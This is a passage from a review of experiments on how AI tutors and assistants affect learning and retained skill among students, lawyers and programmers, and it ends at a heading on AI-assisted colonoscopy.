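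*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, March 2026) is the cleanest test of what a chatbot adds to ordinary practice. The field trial randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to use a mathematics practice platform with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Both versions had the same videos, problems and worked solutions. Students with the AI tutor attempted fewer questions and spent longer on them, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

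The researchers also randomized whether students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, a student who relied on the tutor for one question still had to solve the next. A week later, among students under the rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the first topic they had practiced, and essentially the same on the equivalent topic they had not practiced. The gain was only marginally significant. The rule on its own led students to practice more but produced no clear gain on the later test.

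Students may stop asking an AI tutor for help if it withholds answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students for two years in a school experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education website Khan Academy. The gains were similar to those from using Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake.

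Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that similar disengagement might explain why GPT Tutor did not raise exam scores in Turkey. This is unlikely, because logs from that trial show that students sent GPT Tutor more messages than GPT Base and spent 13 percent more time with it. A simpler explanation is that the control students were also thinking through the problems, using a textbook. If so, the hints let students keep the practice they would have had anyway but added little to it.

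### Steering students toward explanations

If the loss comes from asking for answers, then students should do better on later tests when something steers them away from answers. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool and the researchers randomized how they steered people to use it. Steering raised later test scores in four of them:

- Bastani and colleagues' tutoring instructions raised exam scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the plain chat.
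- Gallegos (2026) gave learners written guidance on using the AI, which raised scores by 0.22.
- Hou and colleagues (2026) had learners follow a structured sequence of prompts, and scores rose by 0.78.
- Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) required learners to take notes while using the AI, and scores rose by 0.13 to 0.14.

This randomized evidence is much better than the comparison of people who happened to ask for hints. But each effect is relative to the same AI without steering, rather than to no AI. In Turkey, the gain of 0.18 standard deviations was just enough to bring students back to the control group's level. The note-taking result is also ambiguous, since taking notes helps people learn with or without AI.

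The two exceptions suggest when steering students' use of AI fails. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students written guidance that reduced how often they pasted questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise. Students who pasted heavily also scored below the control group's average. One explanation for both results is that heavy pasting is partly a sign that a student would not have studied much anyway, so persuading her to stop would not make her study. She might also have started typing the same requests in her own words.

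Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared a tutor that guided students step by step with ordinary ChatGPT and detected no difference in how much students learned. Guidance can only restore thinking that students would otherwise skip, and most of these students may already have been asking ChatGPT to explain things. Most users did so in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, where access to ChatGPT raised later test scores. This explanation is a guess, and the study may simply have been too small to detect a difference.

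Together, the experiments suggest that an AI tutor's effect depends on whether students still do the thinking that the later test requires. Hints, automatic tips and a rule about consecutive correct answers are ways to make them do it. These features don't guarantee a gain over studying without AI, because students without AI may be doing that thinking too.

### Learning loss in ordinary use

Most of these trials gave students a particular tool for a few sessions. Two large studies from 2026 examine what happened over years as students used whatever AI they liked, but neither was randomized.

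Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. They had 30 months of homework and exam records, and a survey from June 2025 in which students gave the month they first used generative AI. About 80 percent had used it by then. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's scores with the change over the same months among students who never adopted. If adopters fall from 100 to 80 while the others stay at 100, the estimated effect is

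(80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20

Within about six months of adoption, homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated losses reached 24 percent on high school entrance exams and 18 percent on college entrance exams.

The way students used AI is consistent with the experimental results. After more than five months with AI, 81 percent of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest students without it. These users scored high on homework but very low on exams. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users scored about as well as non-users on exams.

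The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' scores would have moved in parallel with other students' scores. They did so before adoption, when the two groups' average exam scores differed by only about 0.2 percent. This supports the assumption but doesn't rule out another change at the time of adoption. For example, a student who loses interest in school might start using AI to get her homework out of the way, and her exam scores would fall anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students without AI ever had a six-month drop of more than 20 percent. Their count includes 2022 and 2023, when nearly all students were still without AI, so any who lost interest then would have shown up in that group. Loss of interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain some of it.

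The adoption dates are a bigger problem, because students reported them from memory, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers asked them to check when they had registered their accounts, but nobody verified that they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had reported dates that were too late, scores would have started falling before those dates, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the fall look more gradual without changing its final size. Some students may also have hidden their use from a survey that came through their teachers. Counting them as non-users would make the estimated harm too small.

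None of this explains the earliest adopters. The estimated loss after five months of use was largest in early 2023, at about 25 percent, among students who said they had started in autumn 2022. One group the researchers followed gave October 2022 as its starting month. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it was not legally available in mainland China. Doubao, one of the most popular tools among these students, launched in August 2023. It is hard to see what AI tool could have done their homework well enough to lower their exam marks by a quarter by early 2023. Faulty memory doesn't fully explain the result, because students who had started later would have shown no drop so soon. Either the result was due to chance, as the group was small, or something other than AI lowered their scores.

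This matters most for the entrance exams. Only students who started by June 2023 had two years of use by June 2025, so the losses of 18 and 24 percent are based on these same early adopters. Across all users, the estimated loss on each entrance exam was about 7 percent.

The size of the main effect is also surprising. The 20 percent fall amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, whereas the 17 percent fall in Turkey amounted to 0.2. If scores are normally distributed, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations would take an average student down to about the 8th percentile. Part of the difference arises because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, which evens out good and bad days and roughly halves the spread. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, still about four times the Turkish estimate. A larger effect is plausible, because six months of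 copied homework should do more damage than one session.

The time students saved on homework was only 5 to 6 percent of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues answer that homework is unusually effective practice, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork and learn less in class as well. They may be right, but they did not measure this. The study is fairly good evidence that heavy, unsupervised use of AI lowers exam scores, but poor evidence of how much it lowers them.

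Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform, rather than students' memories. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read and move a plot on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, they should have spent less time on word problems, relative to graph problems, after ChatGPT appeared.

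In 3.2 million records of students using a learning platform between 2015 and 2025, time spent on word problems fell over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. On a college placement test, response times for word problems also fell when students were unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. If students had simply become faster at word problems, they would have been faster under supervision too.

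The evidence that students learned less is weaker. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent of answers had been correct before, a fall of that size would leave about 53 percent correct. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval ranges from a 2 percent fall to a 44 percent fall.

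The finding also depends on the assumption that, without AI, scores on word problems and graph problems would have moved together. The records for this part of the study begin only in 2020, during the pandemic. If students' reading had been getting worse since then, scores would have fallen more on word problems than on graph problems, even among students who never used AI. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that on unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 percent, which worse reading cannot explain. But students using AI during those tests would be enough to explain the rise, so the fall on supervised tests could still have a separate cause.

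The researchers never observed AI use directly, and the students in the learning records were not the same people as those who took the placement tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS. Their data are strong evidence that older students now hand many word problems to AI when unsupervised, but weaker evidence that this explains why students did worse on such problems under supervision.

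## Writing with AI and what the writer retains

An essay, a legal memo or a patent application can be useful no matter who wrote it, unlike the answer to a practice problem. But a better text does not show that its writer knows more about the subject or could write as well alone.

The evidence of harm is weaker for writing than for mathematics practice. In four recent randomized studies, people who had written with AI did no worse on average after it was taken away than people who had worked without it, and some did better. Three of the studies were laboratory or online experiments that followed people for a week at most. The fourth was a field trial in which patent lawyers used the assistant in their ordinary work.

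### An essay and a test a week later

Contractor and Reyes ran a laboratory experiment at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, in spring 2025. They recruited 211 undergraduates for "a study on learning" without mentioning AI. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory reading and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use AI, and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on the screen. Proctors watched both groups.

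Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 205 of the students came back for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay on a different question about the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them there would be more tests, and almost none had looked anything up in between.

| | Control average | Effect of AI access | Effect in standard deviations |
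|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, AI allowed for one group | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 |
| First test, no AI | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later, no AI | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 |
| Essay a week later, no AI | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 |

The first essay mixes the student's work with ChatGPT's. Access to AI raised the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-generated by 22 percentage points, from about 7 percent. The other three rows measure what students could do alone. All four rows show the effect of being offered access, and about two-thirds of the students who were offered it used the ChatGPT account. The estimated effect of using it on test scores is 0.41 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 a week later.

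Part of the immediate gain probably came from cheating. On the first test, 4 percent of control students broke the rules, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher in the AI group. Excluding students who later admitted using unauthorized help reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second session, so the later test is the better measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on that test runs from about −0.2 to 8 points, which is good evidence against an average loss but weaker evidence of a gain.

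A gain would be consistent with other research. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomized experiments, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, and found that students with AI scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher on later unassisted tests than students without it. In their own experiment, both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching, which would help on a test of facts.

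### Having AI explain and having AI write

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. The table compares each group with the control group, in standard deviations.

| What ChatGPT did | Students | First essay | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained or gave feedback | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
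| Wrote for the student | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later their advantage had disappeared. This was almost bound to happen, since AI-detection software flagged 86 percent of the text in those first essays. Seven students are too few to show whether using ChatGPT harmed their later performance compared with not using AI. Their result on the test was −0.24, with an interval from about −1.0 to +0.5.

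The comparison is also not randomized, because students chose how to use ChatGPT, just as people in the fraction experiments chose between hints and answers. Students who had ChatGPT write the essay may have already cared less about the topic. They spent less time on the session, and five of the seven were men, compared with about a quarter of those who asked for explanations. They had answered 43 percent of the questions correctly on a test before the session, against 27 percent in the explanation group, so they did not start out knowing less. The sorting of students into groups is also uncertain, because when the researchers had an AI model classify the same conversations, it put 18 students in the writing group instead of seven.

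### A model of tutoring gains and delegation losses

Contractor and Reyes use a mathematical model to explain how AI could help some students and harm others. In the model, a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both add to her knowledge. Her essay improves with her knowledge and with the effort she puts into writing. She values knowledge and a good essay, but she would rather exert less effort.

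A writer who uses AI as a tutor can learn more from the same amount of research. If she has the AI write the essay instead, the essay's quality no longer depends on what she does.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the consequences. If r is research effort and w is writing effort,

knowledge = θr + 0.5w

essay quality = w + knowledge

where θ is how much she learns from a unit of research, 1 without AI and 1.25 with an AI tutor. She chooses r and w to make knowledge plus essay quality, minus an effort cost of (r² + w²)/2, as large as possible. If she writes the essay herself, her best choice is r = 2θ and w = 2. If AI writes it, effort brings her only knowledge, and her best choice falls to r = θ and w = 0.5.

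| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| AI tutors, she writes | 2.5 | 2 | 4.1 |
| AI writes, no tutoring | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| AI tutors and writes | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

A writer who delegates her essay learns less because she writes less and also reads less, having no essay of her own to improve. She also gains less from the tutor, which adds 1.1 units of knowledge if she writes the essay and about half as much if she doesn't. The tutor makes her research more productive, and she does less research when she delegates.

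In this example, a class with access to AI learns more on average as long as fewer than about half of the students delegate their work to it. At Middlebury, only 9 percent of the students who used ChatGPT had it do the work for them, and another 27 percent mixed delegation with other uses. Even if the average effect there were positive, the students who delegated could have learned less, and the average could be negative in a class where more students delegated.

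How many students delegate their writing to AI depends on what they value. With an AI tutor available, the student in the example would write an essay of quality 6.1 herself, but she would let AI write it even if its essay reached only 4.3, because that saves her effort. If she cared twice as much about knowledge, the AI's essay would have to reach at least 6.6. The Middlebury students had an unusual incentive to learn, since each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. They also had little else to do with any time they saved, because the session was supervised and lasted 35 minutes. A student at home who is graded only on the essay has more reason to delegate it and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. Their result does not contradict the losses among Chinese students who rushed through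 their homework.

The researchers built the model to explain the average gain and the shift toward reading, so its agreement with those results doesn't test it. The model also predicts that students who delegate lose their advantage when they work alone, but in this experiment the evidence for that comes from the same seven students.

Students' choices also depend on what they expect AI to do for them, and those without access expected far too much. Control students guessed that AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, 6.5 times the estimated effect of 3.9. Students with access guessed 3.0. Because access was random, studying with AI in the experiment probably corrected the belief. Experience does not always correct such beliefs. Experienced programmers, for example, have believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

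### Patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Randomly chosen lawyers received a specialized drafting assistant and training in how to use it. Under the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), they were to use it in their daily work between May and October 2025. The plan also included set tasks at the start and end, in which lawyers drafted parts of a patent from an inventor's notes and marked up other people's drafts. Although the trial was a field deployment, its results on skill come from these set tasks.

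Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that access to an AI assistant raised the quality of lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing which lawyers had AI. Junior lawyers (less than seven years' experience) gained more than senior ones.

At 90 days, everyone also marked up a draft without AI. On average, lawyers who had used the assistant did 0.32 standard deviations better than the others, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work. The advantage came mostly from senior lawyers, who did 0.45 standard deviations better. Juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor told Fortune that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg,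 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

A plausible explanation is that a lawyer learns from a suggested claim only if she can already see what is right or wrong with it. A senior lawyer gets months of extra examples to judge, whereas a junior one may simply accept them. But the evidence about juniors is thin, since only 24 took the unaided task and only seven of those had worked without AI, according to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups of 17 and seven, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained.

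Even taken at face value, the result for juniors means that they learned about as much in three months with the assistant as others did without it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the firm does with the time saved.

The gain among seniors is also hard to interpret. The assistant came with training, which may itself have taught lawyers something about good drafts. Forty-two of the 133 lawyers did not complete all the tasks, which would bias the comparison if different kinds of lawyers dropped out of the two groups. Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven researchers. The unaided task measured how well lawyers correct a draft, which is the skill they need to supervise an assistant, but not how well they could write a patent from scratch.

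### Law students who used AI at the start

In fall 2025, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, four law professors at the University of Minnesota, ran a laboratory experiment with about 100 second- and third-year law students. They registered a prediction that students who used AI to understand a set of legal sources would do worse when they later had to apply the law alone.

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources on an obscure area of property law and write a memo summarizing the rule. Half worked without AI, and half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Next, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. They then had an hour, still without AI, to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

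AI improved the first memo by 50 to 70 percent, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. It did not reduce comprehension on the multiple-choice questions, and contrary to the prediction, students who had used it wrote better second memos than the control group. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the better second memos to AI having helped students understand the rule. This advantage disappears when the researchers control for the quality of the first memo.

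A simpler explanation is that students who had used AI were working from better notes, since they could consult their first memo, which AI had helped to write, while writing the second. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the first memo. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of what students retained, and on those the researchers found no harm.

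The researchers also told the students to upload the sources to Gemini, ask for a synthesis, check it against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Without these instructions, some students might have skipped the checking. Schwarcz thinks a different design could have produced the harm he predicted, and he still considers AI's effect on lawyers' long-term development the biggest risk.

In the revision task, weak memos scored higher after students revised them with AI, while strong ones scored lower. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted changes that blurred a precise argument. This is plausible, but every student used AI at that stage, so there was no comparison group. Some memos will have scored high the first time partly because a grader was generous, and those would tend to score lower the second time even if nobody had changed them. The experiment can't separate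 that effect from damage done by the AI.

### A workplace email, with and without help

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45, held between September and November 2025. Participants received an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply that diagnosed it and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

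The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Right after submitting the reply, all participants had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the control group. Less-educated participants who had used it did 0.17 standard deviations better, a small fraction of their gain while using it.

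This is good evidence that people did not just paste in a reply without reading it, but it does not show that they became better at solving such problems, because the questions were about the case they had just worked on. A participant could have learned the root cause from the assistant and repeated it a few minutes later. In the fraction experiments, by contrast, people had to solve new problems after losing the assistant, and they did worse. Cruces and colleagues also treat the follow-up as a check on delegation rather than a general test of skill. They find that heavy users of the assistant did well on the follow-up only if they had put sustained effort into the task, but, as at Middlebury, participants chose their own level of effort.

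Most of the evidence on writing has the same limitation. The second Middlebury essay, written a week later, was on the same topic as the first, so a student could do better because she knew more about carbon capture, without becoming a better writer. These experiments provide evidence on whether people understand what they have just written with AI, but they are too short to detect deskilling or never-skilling.

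### Whether AI makes texts more alike

Even if every writer produces a better text with AI, the texts may become more alike. To detect this, researchers have to compare essays with each other instead of grading them one at a time. Contractor and Reyes used software that turns each essay into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculates how similar two lists are. A score of 1 means that the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Pairs of essays on different topics averaged 0.16, and pairs on the same topic averaged 0.76.

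Essays by control students who answered the same question had an average similarity of 0.788. Access to AI changed this by 0.003, with a confidence interval from about −0.011 to 0.017. For comparison, essays on the same topic were about 0.07 more similar if they answered the same question than if they answered different ones. Any effect of AI was therefore small, and there was none a week later.

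Other researchers have found that AI does make people's work more alike. Contractor and Reyes cite Doshi and Hauser (2024) and Meincke and colleagues (2025), who found less variety across people in AI-assisted writing and brainstorming. They also cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that customer-support agents' messages became more similar. Contractor and Reyes suggest that those tasks have a correct answer or draw people toward the same AI suggestions, whereas an essay question allows many good responses.

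That explanation fits customer support better than brainstorming, which is at least as open-ended as an essay on carbon capture. The Middlebury essays may also have had little room to become more alike, because everyone had the same introductory reading and even the control group's essays closely resembled it, with a similarity of 0.81. People who brainstorm without AI start from different ideas, so a shared source of suggestions can do more to make their ideas alike. In addition, most of the Middlebury students with access to AI never asked it to draft anything.

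Less variety may not harm the individual writer. A support agent loses nothing if her correct answer matches a colleague's, but an applicant might be hurt by a cover letter that reads like everyone else's. Even where variety matters, grades can fail to reflect it. The Signal reports a randomized trial at Bocconi University in Milan in which 1,053 first-year students worked on a business case for 45 minutes. Access to ChatGPT raised grades by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from a control average of 2.09. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more diverse but slightly lowered their grades.

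## Programmers who lose a skill or never acquire it

A programmer who leaves debugging to an assistant may get worse at it (deskilling) or never learn it (never-skilling). Researchers need different evidence to detect each.

To show deskilling, researchers have to test people without the assistant, both before they start using it and again later. They also need a comparison group of similar people who kept working without it, because skills change for other reasons too. Occasionally the later test happens by accident. When outages cut customer-support agents off from their assistant, they kept some of the gains they had made with it.

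Testing beginners before and after they use an assistant can't detect never-skilling, because a beginner can improve and still learn less than she would have without it. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of learners who work without the assistant, and they need to test both groups again later. A low score after one session shows a learning loss, which the trainee might make up the following week. The loss becomes never-skilling if she still lacks the skill when she needs it.

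*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on AI in medicine, adds a third risk, mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from the AI's mistakes. It also points out that an experienced doctor can be a beginner with an unfamiliar kind of case. Programmers are often in this position because new code libraries keep appearing.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, and all wrote Python at least weekly. Shen did the research as a fellow at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

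The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One was a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and to expect a quiz afterward. The quiz had 14 questions on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts, and nobody could use AI for it.

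The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. This is a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and with 26 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The result is good evidence that the assistant reduced learning, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

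The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. That difference may understate the time saved, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. The control group in that pilot got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment. The hints made the experiment a cleaner test of learning Trio, but they also removed some of the work an assistant would save in practice.

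The largest gap was on the debugging questions. The median person in the control group ran into three errors while programming, compared with one in the AI group, and some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing errors taught the control group to debug. That is plausible, but they had not planned in advance to break down the results by question type, and the groups differed in other ways, such as how much time they spent writing code.

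Unlike the Turkish students, these participants noticed the loss, so they could at least go back to what they hadn't understood. The AI group rated their own learning lower than the control group did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

The pilots also show how easily such an experiment can fail. On the first recruitment platform, 35 percent of the control group used AI anyway, and about 25 percent still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to a platform that allowed screen recording so they could check for AI use. Without that check, they would have compared a group that used AI with a group in which some people also used it, and the harm would have looked smaller.

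### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What the participant did | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
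| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the control group, and the twelve in the first three averaged 33 percent. Handing over all the code was the only pattern clearly faster than working alone. The four people who had AI fix one error after another were the slowest and learned the least. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores.

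*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, considers these groups too small to be strong evidence on their own. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the abler ones may have asked the better questions. If quiz scores followed a bell curve, the abler half of the control group would have averaged about 84 percent and the other half about 50. If the assistant had lowered everyone's score by 15 points, those averages would have been 69 and 35, very close to what the two halves of the AI group scored. Ability probably didn't sort people so neatly, but the example shows that people who asked for explanations could have matched the control group's average and still have learned less than they would have without AI. The experiments that randomly steered students toward explanations provide better evidence that explanations help, since most of them raised later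 scores.

The split may help explain why these programmers learned less with AI when the Middlebury students, on average, did not. Half of the programmers relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, while few of the Middlebury students had ChatGPT do their work. The programmers also got a flat $150 and were told to hurry, while the Middlebury students could earn a reward for correct test answers.

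The quiz came right after the task, so the gap might have closed later, but another study suggests that it would not close within two days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who had AI for a coding task with students who did not. Students with AI scored 89 percent on the task, and the others scored 69 percent. On a quiz about the material, students with AI scored 41 percent at the end of the session and 39 percent 48 hours later, while the others scored 53 percent and then 52 percent. Neither group forgot much, so the gap hardly changed. However, one of the quiz questions asked students to recall a line from their own code, and students who didn't write the line could forget it and still be able to program.

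The result is harder to extend to a workplace, because the participants had no reason to expect to use Trio again. An engineer who needed it for her job would use it again the next day, and might learn it then or hand the work to the assistant again. The tool also matters, because GPT-4o answered questions in a chat window, whereas newer coding agents write, run and correct whole programs with little input. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users would have less to think about, but they did not test an agent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that this experiment and similar ones do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. That conclusion is fair, because an hour with one library can show only that people learned less.

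### Experienced developers and the time they thought they saved

Programmers may accept learning less if they believe the assistant saves them a lot of time. Experienced developers have been badly wrong about this.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI,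 running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In the raw data, tasks took 34 percent longer when AI was allowed, but those tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that allowing AI made tasks take 19 percent longer. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown could have been very small.

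The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the experiment they believed it had cut it by about 20 percent. AI had actually increased their time by an estimated 19 percent. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged whether AI was helping. Outside economists and machine-learning researchers also predicted savings, of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

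Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could be why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

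The experiment could not have detected a loss of skill, because each developer did some randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. If using AI had made her a weaker programmer, she would have been slower on both kinds of task, and comparing them would not have revealed the decline. The experiment does show that people can misjudge an assistant's benefit even after many hours of using it. This matters for consent, because a developer may freely choose to give up practice to save time without realizing that she is saving none.

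One participant has since criticized the result because developers chose which tasks to submit. The participant had held back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time. This limits how far the 19 percent slowdown applies beyond the tasks in the experiment, but it doesn't explain why AI slowed developers on those tasks or why they thought it had sped them up.

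METR (2025) also warned against applying the 19 percent figure to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time, and was concerned that people would take the result to mean that AI tools are not useful in general. METR's later experiment pointed toward a speedup, though it gave only weak evidence of the size. The 19 percent figure therefore describes early-2025 tools used by experts and should not be used as an estimate for the coding agents of late 2026.

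### What field trials of coding assistants leave out

The METR experiment measured code quality to some extent, because the developers' work had to pass their projects' usual review. The quality was similar with and without AI, and so was the time spent on changes after review. But poor maintainability shows up months later, when somebody else has to change the code, and the researchers did not track the code for that long. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code relative to the forecast size of the task, which may have left more code to maintain.

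Other field studies provide less evidence about quality. Becker and colleagues describe randomized trials and natural experiments that found gains of 14 to 51 percent in the number of lines of code, saved changes or changes submitted for review. An assistant can raise these counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. The counts also don't measure what a developer could do without the assistant.

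*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, found that the evidence for deskilling in software engineering was limited to industry usage data and developers' own reports. According to the review, no field trial had yet tested how well developers work without their assistant after months of using it. Such a trial would have to randomize developers instead of tasks and give everyone the same debugging test, without AI, at the start and the end. To measure maintainability, the researchers could ask other programmers to modify code from both groups without telling them which group wrote it.

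Supervised programming contests already provide a kind of unassisted test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nothing stops people from using AI, from 2018 to 2025. It linked them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice. The study is observational, so the people who practiced may simply have been more committed. It does show that differences in skill seen in a supervised contest can be missing from records of assisted work.

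Even a well-designed trial with employed developers would miss one way that people can fail to acquire programming skills. *Vibe Coding* warns that if companies stop hiring junior developers because AI can do their work, there will be no senior developers in five to ten years. The people who never acquired the skills would be those who were never hired, so they would not be in either group of the trial.

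### Doctors before and after AI-assisted colonoscopy

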